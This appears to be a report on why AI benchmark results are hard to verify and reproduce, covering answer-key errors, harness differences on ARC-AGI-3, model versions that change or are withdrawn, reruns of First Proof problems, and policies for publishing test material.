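Errors can remain in a test for months even when its material is public. One of FrontierMath's public problems, in a set dated February 2025, had a wording mistake that Epoch AI did not fix until January 2026. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported how many of its tests reject correct repairs. Outsiders could have found these faults themselves, but few people could see FrontierMath's private problems.

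### The same model in two harnesses

Even with a correct answer key, a score depends on the harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game-like environment by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private environments with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with another, called Provider Adapter.

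The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between the many separate requests that make up a game. It keeps only what the harness or the company's service preserves. In the standard harness, the model can write notes for itself, but it loses any reasoning it does not write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that testers cannot read, and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. The model can then build on what it has already worked out about a game.

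The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize gives these results for the four highest settings (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
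| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

At equal effort, the gap is between 36 and 60 points. With Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score, but in the standard harness more reasoning raises it a lot, perhaps because it partly makes up for information the model no longer has. Higher effort settings also cost less, because the model finishes the games in fewer actions.

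Both scores are correct. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer can get from GPT-6 Astra, if the customer's software also preserves the model's reasoning. The 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models tested in the standard harness. But a tester who got 62.7% while trying to confirm a published 99.9% might suspect the developer of cheating, unless both had described their harnesses.

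Smaller choices about how to run a test can also affect scores. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use up to ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because they were increasingly reaching the old limit. When it tested Grok 4 on the old Tier 4, failures in the company's service caused errors on 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. The model scored 2%, or one problem. If it had solved all eight as well, it would have scored 19%.

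### Models that change or disappear

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored lower on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 than OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation, and that the two tests used different selections of problems (180 in OpenAI's, 290 in Epoch AI's).

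The o3 model had also changed since ARC Prize tested it before release. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying that the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and products. Every released version also used less computation than the one ARC Prize had tested, so outsiders could not repeat the December run even if they had the questions.

OpenAI had also announced two scores for the smaller o3-mini, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Someone from Epoch AI wrote in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that Epoch's own test gave 11%, and that the public almost certainly could not get the higher performance from the model.

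A harness that uses several models is especially hard to preserve. The version of ProofCouncil that solved nine problems in October uses five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof. If a company withdraws one of them, or changes it without changing its name, nobody can repeat that run exactly. A date in a model's name helps to identify the version but does not keep it available. Humanize, the only system that solved no problems, runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, so anyone who keeps a copy of the weights and the code can rerun it.

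Open weights also let the tester choose who receives the questions. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, to protect FrontierMath's problems. The model did equally well on public benchmarks through Fireworks and through DeepSeek's own service. But requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290.

Testers who save a model's answers can grade them again after the model is no longer available. When Epoch AI found the fault in its marking program in January, it only had to mark the old answers again. Another Tier 4 problem had a mistake in the question itself, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%. Testers can't do this with a model that its developer has withdrawn, so some older models can never get a complete score on a corrected test.

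### Running First Proof's October problems again

First Proof published enough material for outsiders to attempt a rerun. Jiang and colleagues gave the October problems to their system Ansatz and report that it proved nine of the ten, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. GPT-6 Astra had solved the tenth, about geodesic boundaries, with a single prompt, but Ansatz used about 83 million tokens over roughly nine hours without finishing a proof.

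Jiang and colleagues ran a new system on old problems, under different rules. They lifted their time limit for two problems and continued the search. A language model decided which proofs to accept, and no expert has graded them. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the nine with the referees' scores.

The work on the June problems shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. In one version of Ansatz, the models that wrote intermediate results also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. After that, one problem no longer counted as solved. The 206 were not a random sample, so the error rate for all the accepted results could be higher or lower. The full system already used a separate reviewer, but it was also a language model.

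First Proof published the human solutions on 14 October, so a system with web access may find them in a rerun, and a later model may have learned them in training. A correct proof from a rerun therefore doesn't show that the system could have solved the problem while its solution was secret. Using a model trained before October and cutting off its web access would remove most of this risk, but it would also change the conditions for systems that originally searched the web.

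Repeating the grading does not have this problem, because the systems finished their solutions before the answers came out. Other experts can mark those solutions even years later, with help from the published human proofs.

Testers need new material to find out whether a result holds more generally. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the model may have learned a lot about it in training. Epoch AI therefore also tested the model on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, the model won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

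The result suggests that the model's skill does not come only from knowledge of the original game. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and the best human players also win more often there, about 95% of the time compared with 85%. The comparison therefore cannot show how much knowledge of the original contributed to the first score.

### What to publish, and when

Test owners have chosen different compromises between secrecy and openness:

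| Policy | Example | What outsiders can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything after one use | First Proof | The grading, and the run while the models remain available | Each round needs new problems |
| Publish a sample and keep the rest | FrontierMath | The format and the sample problems | Errors in the rest can go unnoticed |
| Publish on a later date | Soohak | Nothing in the private questions until then, everything afterwards | Checks come late |

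First Proof finished its October tests on the 5th and published the full record, including the problems and code, at a set hour on the 14th. Readers could therefore dispute a verdict while people were still discussing the results. The organisers have to find ten more problems for January 2027. This is practical for a small test but would be very expensive for one with hundreds of problems.

If FrontierMath's twelve public problems were as faulty as the rest, about five had errors, which could have alerted outsiders to faults in the private ones. But an owner can choose its best problems for the sample or check them more carefully, so a clean sample would not show that the private problems are sound. Outsiders also cannot check the corrections that Epoch AI made in June. Models helped with the review, and if a model's mistake led a reviewer to change a correct answer, that model and any others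 that make the same mistake would now score points for the wrong answer.

Secrecy matters less once models approach full marks. Later models can barely improve on GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4, so publishing the problems would do little harm and would let others check the corrections and the old scores. But Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to publish the ones OpenAI owns.

An owner can commit in advance to releasing the test material on a fixed date, but the length of the delay matters. First Proof's February answers were released after about a week, according to Harvard FAS, while Soohak's questions were to stay private until late 2026. By then, developers and governments may already have acted on the scores, and the models tested may no longer be available. The owner can also miss the release date. A hash commitment would show that the published questions are the ones used in the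 test, but it cannot ensure that the owner publishes them.

Unsolved problems avoid much of this conflict. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that FrontierMath Erdős has public problems, a public harness and a fixed spending limit. Anyone can recheck a proof in Lean or, for about $20,000, repeat GPT-6 Astra's official run, although a repeat becomes less informative as people publish solutions.

### Outside reviews of benchmarks

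In autumn 2026, Epoch AI began reviewing AI benchmarks. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the aim is to provide a consistent source of information about benchmark quality. In the round announced on 23 October, Epoch AI rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", according to Mantell and Stewart. It did not have enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

Half of the eight benchmarks were therefore impossible to judge. Eight is too few to estimate how common this is, and a benchmark without a verdict may still be a good one. Epoch AI also builds its own benchmarks, so it has some interest in how other people's compare. Favourable ratings should also be treated with caution, since FrontierMath's early reviewers were expert mathematicians with full access to the problems and missed most of the errors. Owners of private tests could make reviews easier without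 releasing any questions by publishing their harness, their settings and a record of the errors they have found.
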